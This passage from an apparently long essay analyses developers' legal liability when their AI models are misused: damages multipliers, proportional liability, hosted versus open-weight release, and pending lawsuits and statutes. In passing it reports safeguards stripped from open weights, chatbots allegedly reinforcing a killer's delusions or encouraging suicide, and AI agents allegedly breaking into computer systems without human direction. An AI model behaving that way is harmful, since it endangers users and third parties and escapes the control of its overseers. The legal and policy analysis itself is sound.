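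*Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo 2010) takes the same view and criticizes the US Supreme Court for treating ten times compensatory damages as the ceiling on punitive damages. A defendant at that ceiling pays eleven times the harm, including compensation. This makes up for the cases in which it escapes liability only if q, the chance that it is held liable, is at least about 9 percent. If victims can trace one attack in 50, the developer still expects to pay only 22 percent of the harm.

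The developer's assets set another ceiling. Once the harm has occurred, the developer expects to pay

q × min(A, H/q) = min(qA, H).

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that does $1 billion of harm, and the probability q that it is held liable is 10 percent. Damages would have to be $10 billion for its expected payment to equal the harm, but it can pay only $5 billion, so it expects to pay $500 million, or half the harm. For the developer to bear all of the harm, q has to be at least the harm divided by its assets (H/A), which here is 20 percent. If the harm exceeds the developer's assets, no damages multiplier is enough.

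The table compares that developer with one that has $240 billion, roughly Anthropic's cash in late 2026. It leaves out the legal ceiling and other creditors' claims.

| Harm | $5 billion developer: lowest q that works | $5 billion developer: share of harm borne if q is 10% | $240 billion developer: lowest q that works | $240 billion developer: share of harm borne if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
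| $100 million | 2% | 100% | 0.04% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 50% | 0.4% | 100% |
| $20 billion | None | 2.5% | 8.3% | 100% |
| $200 billion | None | 0.25% | 83% | 12% |

Multiplied damages therefore suit a rich host whose users commit many scams that are hard to trace. They do little when the developer is poor or the harm is very large.

When a host has limited assets, multiplying damages can even discourage precautions. Suppose the host that could spend $5 million on a response team is worth $160 million and escapes liability half the time. With ordinary damages, it expects to lose $8 million without the team and $7.5 million with it, so it pays for the team. If the court doubles the damages to make up for escape, the expected cost without the team is still $8 million, because the host cannot lose more than it owns. With the team, the host would owe $100 million after an attack, which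 it can pay, so its expected cost rises to $10 million and it gets rid of the team.

A multiplier based on the average developer's chance of escaping liability would also reward hosts for deleting evidence. If the average chance of being held liable is 10 percent, courts would charge ten times the harm. A host that kept thorough records and was held liable for 40 percent of the attacks on its service would then expect to pay four times the harm it did, while a host that kept no records and was held liable for 5 percent would expect to pay half the harm. A court could set a separate multiplier for each host, but it would have to know how many attacks each had escaped paying for. It might be simpler to require hosts to keep records.

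### When nobody knows which model it was

A multiplier works only if at least some victims can prove which model an attacker used. In an ordinary civil case, the hospital must show that a particular developer's model more likely than not contributed to the attack. If five models are equally likely to have written the malware, the probability for each is 20 percent, and the hospital loses against all five developers.

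Under proportional liability, each developer pays a share of the harm equal to the probability that its model was responsible, so in this case each would pay $10 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan group this rule with escape from suit, because the defendant pays only a fraction of the harm. Their grouping is right if a court applies the rule only to the developer whose model was responsible. If the court applies it to every candidate in every doubtful case, each developer also pays for attacks in which its model played no part. When the court's probabilities are accurate, the overpayments and underpayments cancel out over time, and each developer expects to pay for exactly the harm its own model does. If there were a 40 percent chance that the attacker had used no model, the developers together should pay only 60 percent of the harm.

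Proportional liability can also reduce the judgment-proof problem. Suppose five developers, each worth $5 billion, are equally likely to have supplied the model behind a $20 billion attack. If the hospital and the other victims could prove whose model it was, that developer would go bankrupt and they would collect only $5 billion. Under the proportional rule, each developer owes $4 billion, and the victims collect the full $20 billion. Each developer also has a stronger incentive to prevent harm, because paying a fifth of the damages from attacks involving any of the five models means it expects to pay for the full harm its own model might do. But after one such attack, each developer would have only $1 billion left to pay for the next.

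Courts have used a cruder version of this approach. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. Around 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few daughters could show which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills in question.

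Market share was a reasonable guide to risk because all the pills were alike. AI models differ greatly in what they will help an attacker do. Suppose a careful developer has 90 percent of the market and its model contributes to 10 attacks, while a careless one has 10 percent and its model contributes to 90. If each attack costs $1 million, market-share liability charges the careful developer $90 million and the careless one $10 million. If the careless developer prevented all 90 of its attacks, it would save only $9 million. A developer that prevents a dollar of harm saves only its market share of that dollar, so small developers have very little reason to take care.

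Nobody can measure the market share of a public-weight model with much confidence either, since people copy the weights from one another and run them in private. A court would do better to estimate directly the probability that each model was involved. Experts could prompt each candidate model to write similar malware, note which ones refuse or fail, and compare the style of the code. These estimates would be rough, but so is a rule that leaves the hospital with nothing unless one model's probability of involvement exceeds 50 percent.

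Dividing the damages does not recover the shares of developers that cannot pay. In 1988 the California court decided that each DES maker owed only its own share, so the shares of companies that had gone out of business went unpaid. If two of the hospital's five candidates were a bankrupt startup and a foreign company with no assets the court could reach, the hospital would collect $30 million of its $50 million.

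## What changes when the weights are public?

Publishing a model's weights makes attacks harder to trace and takes away most of the developer's means of preventing them. A company that hosts a model can close extortionists' accounts the same day it learns they are using it, but one that has published the weights can do little more than warn people.

### The controls a developer gives up

The table compares what the two kinds of developer can do once people are using the model. It draws mainly on Ramakrishnan's account.

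| Control | Hosted access | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The host can reserve some abilities for users who prove who they are | Anyone can download the model |
| Monitoring | The host can watch requests, including attempts to retrain the model for harm | The developer cannot see private use |
| Suspension | The host can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Correction | The host can fix a flaw for every user at once | The developer can post a new version, but old copies keep the flaw |
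| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation |

Public weights make it harder to correct a model that causes harm nobody intended. If a hosted model turns out to encourage suicidal users to kill themselves, the host can retrain it, and every later conversation will use the new version. When the weights are public, everyone running the old version has to notice the problem and switch to the new one.

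The host's controls are far from perfect. Ramakrishnan cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best-protected ones took longer to defeat. A host also loses its controls if someone steals the weights.

Anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards built into public weights. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer has little power to enforce that ban. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

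### Care that has to come before release

A publisher therefore has to take nearly all of its precautions before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models recognizes that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* To do this, the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and released gpt-oss. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai also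 held back a model's weights for safety testing, because the model had become better at exploiting software flaws.

Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after its release. A developer that hosts its model can respond to such a discovery, but one that publishes the weights has to guess beforehand what others will find.

Developers have a reason to host a model first, because they can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they're public. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $700 million of extra benefit, and is equally likely to add $200 million or $1.6 billion of expected harm. Publishing at once would leave society $200 million worse off on average. If a few months of hosting would reveal which harm figure was right, the developer could publish only if it was the lower one, for an average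 gain of $250 million.

A developer can also try to make a model less able to do harm, which leaves less for safeguards to block. The Beijing company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a hosted service in October 2026 while promising to publish the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

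Moonshot then tested the model's ability to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

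The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they protect potential victims less than that doubling suggests. If the model's failures were independent, an attacker with two flaws to try would exploit at least one 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent with the unfiltered version. The test also does not show how much of the lost ability a modifier could restore.

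Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Ramakrishnan says work on robust safeguards has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is far too early to dismiss these methods, though they note that critics find them easy to get around or harmful to a model's useful abilities.

### The two forms of release compared

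The $200 billion example can show what the loss of control might cost. If the comprehensive safety regime depends on monitoring users, only a host can adopt it. The best a publisher can do is the advanced regime, which costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

Open release then costs society $50 million in safety work and $1 billion in expected harm, or $1.05 billion in total. Hosted access with the comprehensive regime costs $400 million. Open release is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed those of the hosted model by more than $650 million.

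Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for the whole catastrophe bears all of this $650 million difference, while poorer developers bear much less. The table gives each firm's lowest expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Firm's assets | Hosted access | Open release | Extra cost of open release to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| $20 billion | 150 | 150 | 0 |
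| $40 billion | 240 | 250 | 10 |
| $100 billion | 300 | 550 | 250 |
| $200 billion or more | 400 | 1,050 | 650 |

The firm with $5 billion chooses the basic $10 million regime whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. It would not pay for the monitoring that makes hosting safer, so liability gives it no reason to prefer hosting. It will publish if doing so saves the expense of running the model or wins it more attention. Even a firm with $40 billion would publish for any advantage worth more than $10 million.

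These figures assume that victims can always hold the developer liable. Ramakrishnan argues that the difficulty of proving which model an attacker used gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Suppose that victims always succeed against a host, but succeed against a publisher with probability q. For a developer that can pay in full, open release with the advanced regime then has an expected cost, in millions of dollars, of

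50 + 1,000q,

compared with 400 for hosted access. If q is below 35 percent, strict liability makes open release the cheaper choice.

A negligence rule can favour open release even when victims can always trace the model. If a court expects the comprehensive regime from a host but only the advanced regime from a publisher, a careful developer spends $200 million if it hosts the model but only $50 million if it publishes the weights, so the rule would reward it for giving up the ability to take stronger precautions.

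Ramakrishnan answers that a publisher also risks being found negligent for choosing open release without a good reason. A developer that can pay in full would prefer hosting if it put the chance of such a finding above 15 percent, because its expected cost of publishing would then exceed $200 million. The $5 billion firm would still have no reason to prefer hosting, because it can always return to the basic regime and publish for $60 million, the same as its cost of hosting.

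In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma are less confident that the law will discourage publication. A developer that has given up control can argue that it did not cause what others did with the model, and that nobody can build permanent safeguards into something designed to be modified. They conclude that the kind of openness that is hardest to reverse may carry the least legal risk.

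### No price to carry the damages

A liable host can include its expected damages in its price, adding about one cent per request in the earlier example. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. If people download the model 10 million times and it causes $1 billion of expected harm, each download causes $100 of harm on average, but nobody who downloads it has to take that into account. Charging $100 per download would do little to solve the problem, because buyers could share copies with everyone else.

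A developer that gives its weights away has to recover any damages it pays from another source, if it can. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service might raise the price of the service, but this would mostly discourage people who had nothing to do with the harm. A university laboratory may have nothing to sell. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have justified strict liability for sellers partly by arguing that a seller can spread the cost of compensation among the businesses in its distribution chain. He thinks this reason does not apply to a hobbyist who builds a free application on a public model. It applies only weakly to a developer that gives its model away and has no other business.

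When residual liability raises a product's price, harmless buyers may be the first to leave, as in Hay and Spier's example. A free model has the advantage of keeping its harmless users, because it has no price to raise.

### Who should pay for a modified model?

Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a developer's weights and carelessly retrains them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness.

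Hay and Spier's argument about users who can pay supports him. The university has a financial reason to test its work if it has to pay for the harm, and none if the developer pays instead. The developer can't easily test the modified model itself, because when the weights are public it may not know the model exists.

Even well-meaning modifiers need this incentive. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that ordinary retraining could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, often without standard tests detecting it.

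But most individuals who modify a model have too few assets for the threat of damages to make them careful, and an anonymous modifier may expect to pay nothing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed were already available online, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

According to Ramakrishnan, the AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the models underneath them. This works well for the university, which controls its application and can probably compensate the patient, but it would leave victims with nobody to sue when the person who modified the model is anonymous. Ramakrishnan rejects the idea that developers should owe nothing when they foreseeably enable misuse or modification.

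One compromise would hold the developer residually liable only for modifications it could have predicted. A university that adapted the model for diagnosis would still have a reason to test its version, and the developer would have to consider before release that somebody was almost certain to remove the safeguards. The developer still could not supervise modifiers, so the extra liability could improve only what it does before publication, such as filtering the training data or deciding to host the model instead of releasing the weights.

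Nobel and colleagues consider two other possible defendants. Courts could hold a website that distributes models liable for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented. The site can take down a dangerous version, which slows its spread even though existing copies remain. Courts could also require companies that use open models to check the available safety information, with more checking for riskier uses. But too much liability could cause websites to stop distributing models and discourage companies from using open ones. It could also shut down volunteer projects, which usually have neither the savings nor the insurance to survive a lawsuit.

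### When similar models are already public

A new open release does less additional harm if attackers already have something as good. Moonshot relied on this idea when it said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks in its hacking test, compared with 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash and 90.5 percent for the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Filtering may therefore have kept the release from adding to attackers' abilities.

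However, the averages can't settle the matter, because if the two models fail at different tasks, an attacker who has both could in principle solve every task.

Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier. That comparison is less reassuring, because closed models run under their hosts' controls. British and American government testers had earlier compared the original Kimi K3 with other models in a simulated attack on a company's network. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions. An attacker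 might therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger hosted one.

In the same tests, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. A series of releases can greatly increase what attackers can do, even if each release adds only a little.

Each developer can also argue that its release adds no harm because others would publish similar models anyway. Suppose one public model creates $1 billion of expected harm and a second, similar model adds none. Two developers would each gain $300 million from publishing, after paying for precautions, and each would owe damages only for the harm its release adds. A developer that expects the other to publish expects to owe nothing, so it publishes too. If both reason this way, together they gain $600 million while society bears $1 billion of expected harm.

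If each developer expected the other to hold back, neither would publish, because the first to publish would owe $1 billion. But a judgment-proof firm may publish anyway. With a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, a firm worth $5 billion expects to lose only $25 million, so it publishes for the $300 million gain. The other developer's release then adds no harm, however rich that developer is. A foreign publisher whose assets no court can reach would have the same effect. Hosting also becomes less useful, because its controls mostly divert attackers to the public model.

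If courts charge developers only for the harm they add, each can avoid liability by pointing to the other's model. A court could instead charge the full harm to the developer whose model the attacker used. If attackers used the two models equally often, each developer would expect to pay $500 million and neither would publish. But if a model from a bankrupt or foreign developer were already public, this rule would also stop the second developer from making a release worth $300 million that did no additional harm.

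How much harm a developer adds can depend partly on the order and timing of releases. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. If a comparable model would have appeared anyway, an early release adds only the harm done in the meantime. If the $1 billion of expected harm were spread evenly over five years and the release came one year early, it would have added $200 million of harm.

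### How much harm should the developer be charged for?

Openness can also prevent attacks. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US government's cybersecurity agency that most security experts believed openly sharing security tools helped defenders more than attackers. He expects that publishing models with strong hacking abilities may often become desirable once such models are common, but he treats the overall effect of AI on attack and defence as unknown.

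If an open model leads to $1 billion of expected harm but helps defenders prevent $700 million of other harm, its net harm is $300 million. Charging the developer the full $1 billion could stop a worthwhile release. Strict liability creates the same problem with other external benefits.

One solution would be to charge the developer 30 percent of each victim's loss. This gives the right total but weakens the developer's incentive to make the model safer. Suppose that $50 million of data filtering would prevent $100 million of harm without affecting defenders. The developer would save only $30 million in damages, so it would not do the filtering. If it owed full damages and received a separate $700 million credit for the help to defenders, it would save $100 million by filtering and would go ahead. The credit would be hard to calculate, because a hospital that avoided an attack may never know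 that it did.

A comparison with hosted access should count only the benefits of open release that hosting could not provide. If giving verified security teams access to a hosted model would prevent $500 million of the $700 million in attacks, open release adds only $200 million. In the $200 billion example, open release would then need more than $450 million in other benefits to be the better choice.

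Some of these benefits might come from research, since outsiders often need the weights to study how a model works. A developer could give the weights only to trusted researchers, which Ramakrishnan describes as a middle option between hosting and publication. The developer would then decide who could examine its model, and researchers it turned away would lose the independence that public weights give them.

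## When do courts and statutes hold a developer liable for misuse?

In the United States, third parties have difficulty holding a developer liable for someone else's crime. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered an AI developer to compensate a third party for what a user did with its model. The statutes passed so far do little to help these plaintiffs.

### What an injured stranger must prove

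A hospital that sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached this duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law allows damages for that kind of harm.

Victims of a cyberattack may struggle to recover their losses through a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In 2019, for example, California's highest court ruled that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. The family of a patient who died because an attack shut down the hospital's equipment would therefore have a stronger claim than a company whose only loss was $50 million in sales. Ramakrishnan wants courts to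 extend the duty to cases where a model itself acts like a fraudster, but that would not obviously help the victim of a human fraudster who used the model as a tool.

To prove breach, the hospital needs evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. This inference would rarely help in misuse cases, because a model that writes working code for someone hiding a criminal purpose may be doing what its developer built it to do.

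To prove causation, the hospital must show that the model made a difference, which is hard if the attacker could have got the same code elsewhere. It must also show proximate cause, meaning a link between the carelessness and the harm that is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. A deliberate crime can break that link. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing accused ICI of selling explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertilizer. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the bomber's crime had come between the sale and the injuries.

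The hospital has to win on every point. Suppose its chances are 50 percent on duty, then 60 percent on breach and 50 percent on causation. Its overall chance is 15 percent. Even if victims could always trace the model, q would be only 0.15, and a solvent developer would expect to pay $150 million for every $1 billion of harm.

### Duties to guard against other people's crimes

A bystander normally has no legal duty to protect people from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's highest court explained that this changes if the defendant helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The best-known example of such a relationship is in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist must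 take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

A developer built the model, so it is not quite a bystander when someone misuses it. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, says that conduct can be careless if it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing. Liability may depend largely on whether a judge thinks the developer helped create the danger or merely failed to stop a criminal.

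A related rule, negligent entrustment, makes people liable for giving something dangerous to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The rule could apply to a company that hosts a model and keeps serving a user after reading his plans for an attack, but it would hardly apply to one that publishes a model's weights.

Judges also worry about unlimited liability. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the possible claimants were too numerous and their connection to the manufacturers too remote. The court also refused to divide the damages by market share, partly because the risk created by marketing differed from company to company. That objection applies to AI models too.

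But a federal judge in New York took a broader view in 2003, when he allowed people injured on the ground on September 11 to sue the airlines. He thought the airlines were best placed to keep hijackers off planes. If courts reason this way about AI, a developer's control over access to its model will count in favour of holding that it owes a duty to people harmed by misuse. That would add to the legal advantages of publishing weights.

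### Why sellers of dangerous goods escape strict liability

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. In the American Law Institute's current version of the rule, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting qualifies because a careful crew can still send rock through a neighbour's roof. A risk that exists only because criminals misuse a model fits the rule badly, since a criminal is not taking reasonable care.

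Courts also distinguish between selling a dangerous thing and using it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped it. He reasoned that, for strict liability, danger is a property of activities, not substances, and that carelessness had probably caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. Other courts have rejected similar claims against gunmakers because the dangerous activity is the shooting, not the sale.

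In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court agreed that selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity, but it created a new form of strict liability for cheap, easily hidden handguns that it thought were useful mainly to criminals. Maryland's legislature abolished this liability three years later. A court could try to create similar liability for a model that somebody had stripped of its safeguards and advertised to hackers. Such liability would be much harder to apply to a general model with millions of honest users.

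### Are published weights a product?

American law also imposes a form of strict liability on businesses that sell defective products, and injured bystanders can sue under it. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, and in 2025 the judge refused to dismiss her claim that the chatbot's design was defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the judge rejected the defendants' blanket argument about software. She treated the chatbot as a product where the claim concerned the app's design, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

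In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. Model weights seem more like software than like a book, because people run them rather than read them.

The seller must also have distributed the product commercially. Giving it away can count as commercial distribution if the purpose is to promote another business. This liability might therefore cover a company that publishes weights to win cloud customers, but not a student who posts a modified model as a hobby. Ramakrishnan expects many open-source releases to fall outside it.

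A developer could argue that it is not liable for a model's design if someone else removed the safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after the factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew customers altered the gates. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. But such a warning would not protect anyone from an attacker who removes a model's safeguards on purpose.

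### The firearms precedent

From 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued the gun industry over shootings, and in 2005 Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act bars most civil suits against manufacturers and sellers for harm caused by the criminal misuse of a gun. Victims can still sue for negligent entrustment, for example, or when a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. They can also sue over a defective design, unless the gun was fired in a deliberate criminal act.

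Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 overcame the statute by suing over how the manufacturer, Remington, marketed the killer's rifle. Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington was bankrupt by then, and its insurers paid.

Mexico instead accused American gun companies of aiding and abetting dealers who supplied drug cartels, which would have been a knowing violation of gun-sale laws. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred the suit. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The Court reasoned that the manufacturers did not take part in dealers' crimes merely by knowing that some unidentified dealers broke the law and doing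 too little about it.

AI developers have no immunity statute of this kind, so the decision does not prevent a negligence claim against them. But the decision makes aiding and abetting hard to prove against a publisher of weights, because the publisher knows only that some people who download a model will be criminals. A host that has read a particular user's plans is more exposed to liability, but it would still need to have culpably helped that user.

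### What courts have decided about AI so far

*First County Bank v. OpenAI* is the leading example of a third party's claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank, as executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's belief that he was the target of a conspiracy. It also alleges that when he said his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT described this as part of an assassination attempt. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the claims include both negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn.

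If these allegations are true, the case is stronger than the one against the fertilizer company, because the model helped form the killer's intention. But no court had tested the allegations when a judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused the suits until a trial judge took over. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the bank's suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October, lawyers bringing four new suits expected them to join the same proceeding.

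Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that suit in favour of the state case. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. According to Courthouse News, he said that a model that encourages self-harm raises different questions from one that encourages harm to others, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other. Adams's estate may therefore need its own evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the danger that users would harm others.

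The largest group of claims by strangers concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered her a credible threat and wanted to alert the Canadian police. They also allege that the company's public relations side overruled the investigators, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for calling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting them.

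By November there were 41 suits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the main argument over duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the rule about therapists and says that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects chatbot conversations as it protects books. OpenAI had earlier asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where, McIntyre reports, plaintiffs fear that some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The court had not ruled on OpenAI's November request to throw out the suits when McIntyre wrote.

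A ruling for the families could discourage hosts from reviewing conversations, because what they read might create a duty to act. A ruling for OpenAI would leave a host free to do nothing after its staff recognized a threat. Neither problem would arise for a publisher of weights.

In another suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe says she told OpenAI about a user who was stalking her. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she is right, OpenAI can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the danger to her.

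A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company because users of its Grok model depicted them in sexual deepfakes. A judge refused in September 2026 to pause that case or move it to Texas, but did not decide whether the company is liable, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

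Courts have only begun to address whether free speech protections cover AI output. In the *Garcia* case, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," according to Futurism. An older case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), shows that even a book can create liability. A federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of a motion in the case, that it intended to help criminals, and no mainstream AI developer is likely to concede that.

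All of these AI suits concern hosted services. The best-known American suit over public weights, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is about copyright. In 2024 a judge let artists pursue a claim that Stability, by distributing its image model, had induced others to infringe their copyrights. No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer that releases weights publicly must compensate a stranger physically injured by a criminal who used them.

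Governments and advocacy groups are suing as well, but mostly not to compensate strangers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, chiefly for allegedly misleading the public about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Four groups are asking a California court for orders against five developers over AI agents that allegedly broke into computer systems without human direction (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Such suits could change how developers behave, but the hospital would still have to bring its own suit.

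### What the new statutes add

The table compares the main American safety statutes with the European Union's new product liability rules.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can victims sue under it? | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety plans and reports on new models; report serious incidents to the state | No; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Covered |
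| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Covered |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of products, including software, and in some cases importers | Pay for harm caused by defects | Yes, but only individuals, for certain kinds of harm | Free and open-source software exempt if supplied outside commercial activity |

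The American penalties are small. In the $200 billion example, even the basic safety regime cost $10 million, so avoiding a $1 million fine would not justify the expense. The statutes may help victims more by producing evidence. If a developer breaks its own published safety plan, a victim can cite that as evidence of carelessness, which also gives developers a reason to promise little. Ramakrishnan notes that California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. A victim's lawyer might quote that language, even though it creates no right to sue.

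Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It has little bearing on misuse, where the developer argues that a human committed the crime.

Rhode Island's SB 358, introduced in 2025, would create a form of strict liability for AI developers. A developer would be liable if an AI agent's conduct would be wrongful for a human being and neither the user nor anyone who modified the agent intended or could have foreseen it. Weil, who helped design the bill, gives the example of an agent that steals people's identities after a user asks it to start a profitable internet business. The bill would not make the developer liable to a hospital attacked with its model, because the attacker intends the harm. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers on principles borrowed from product liability.

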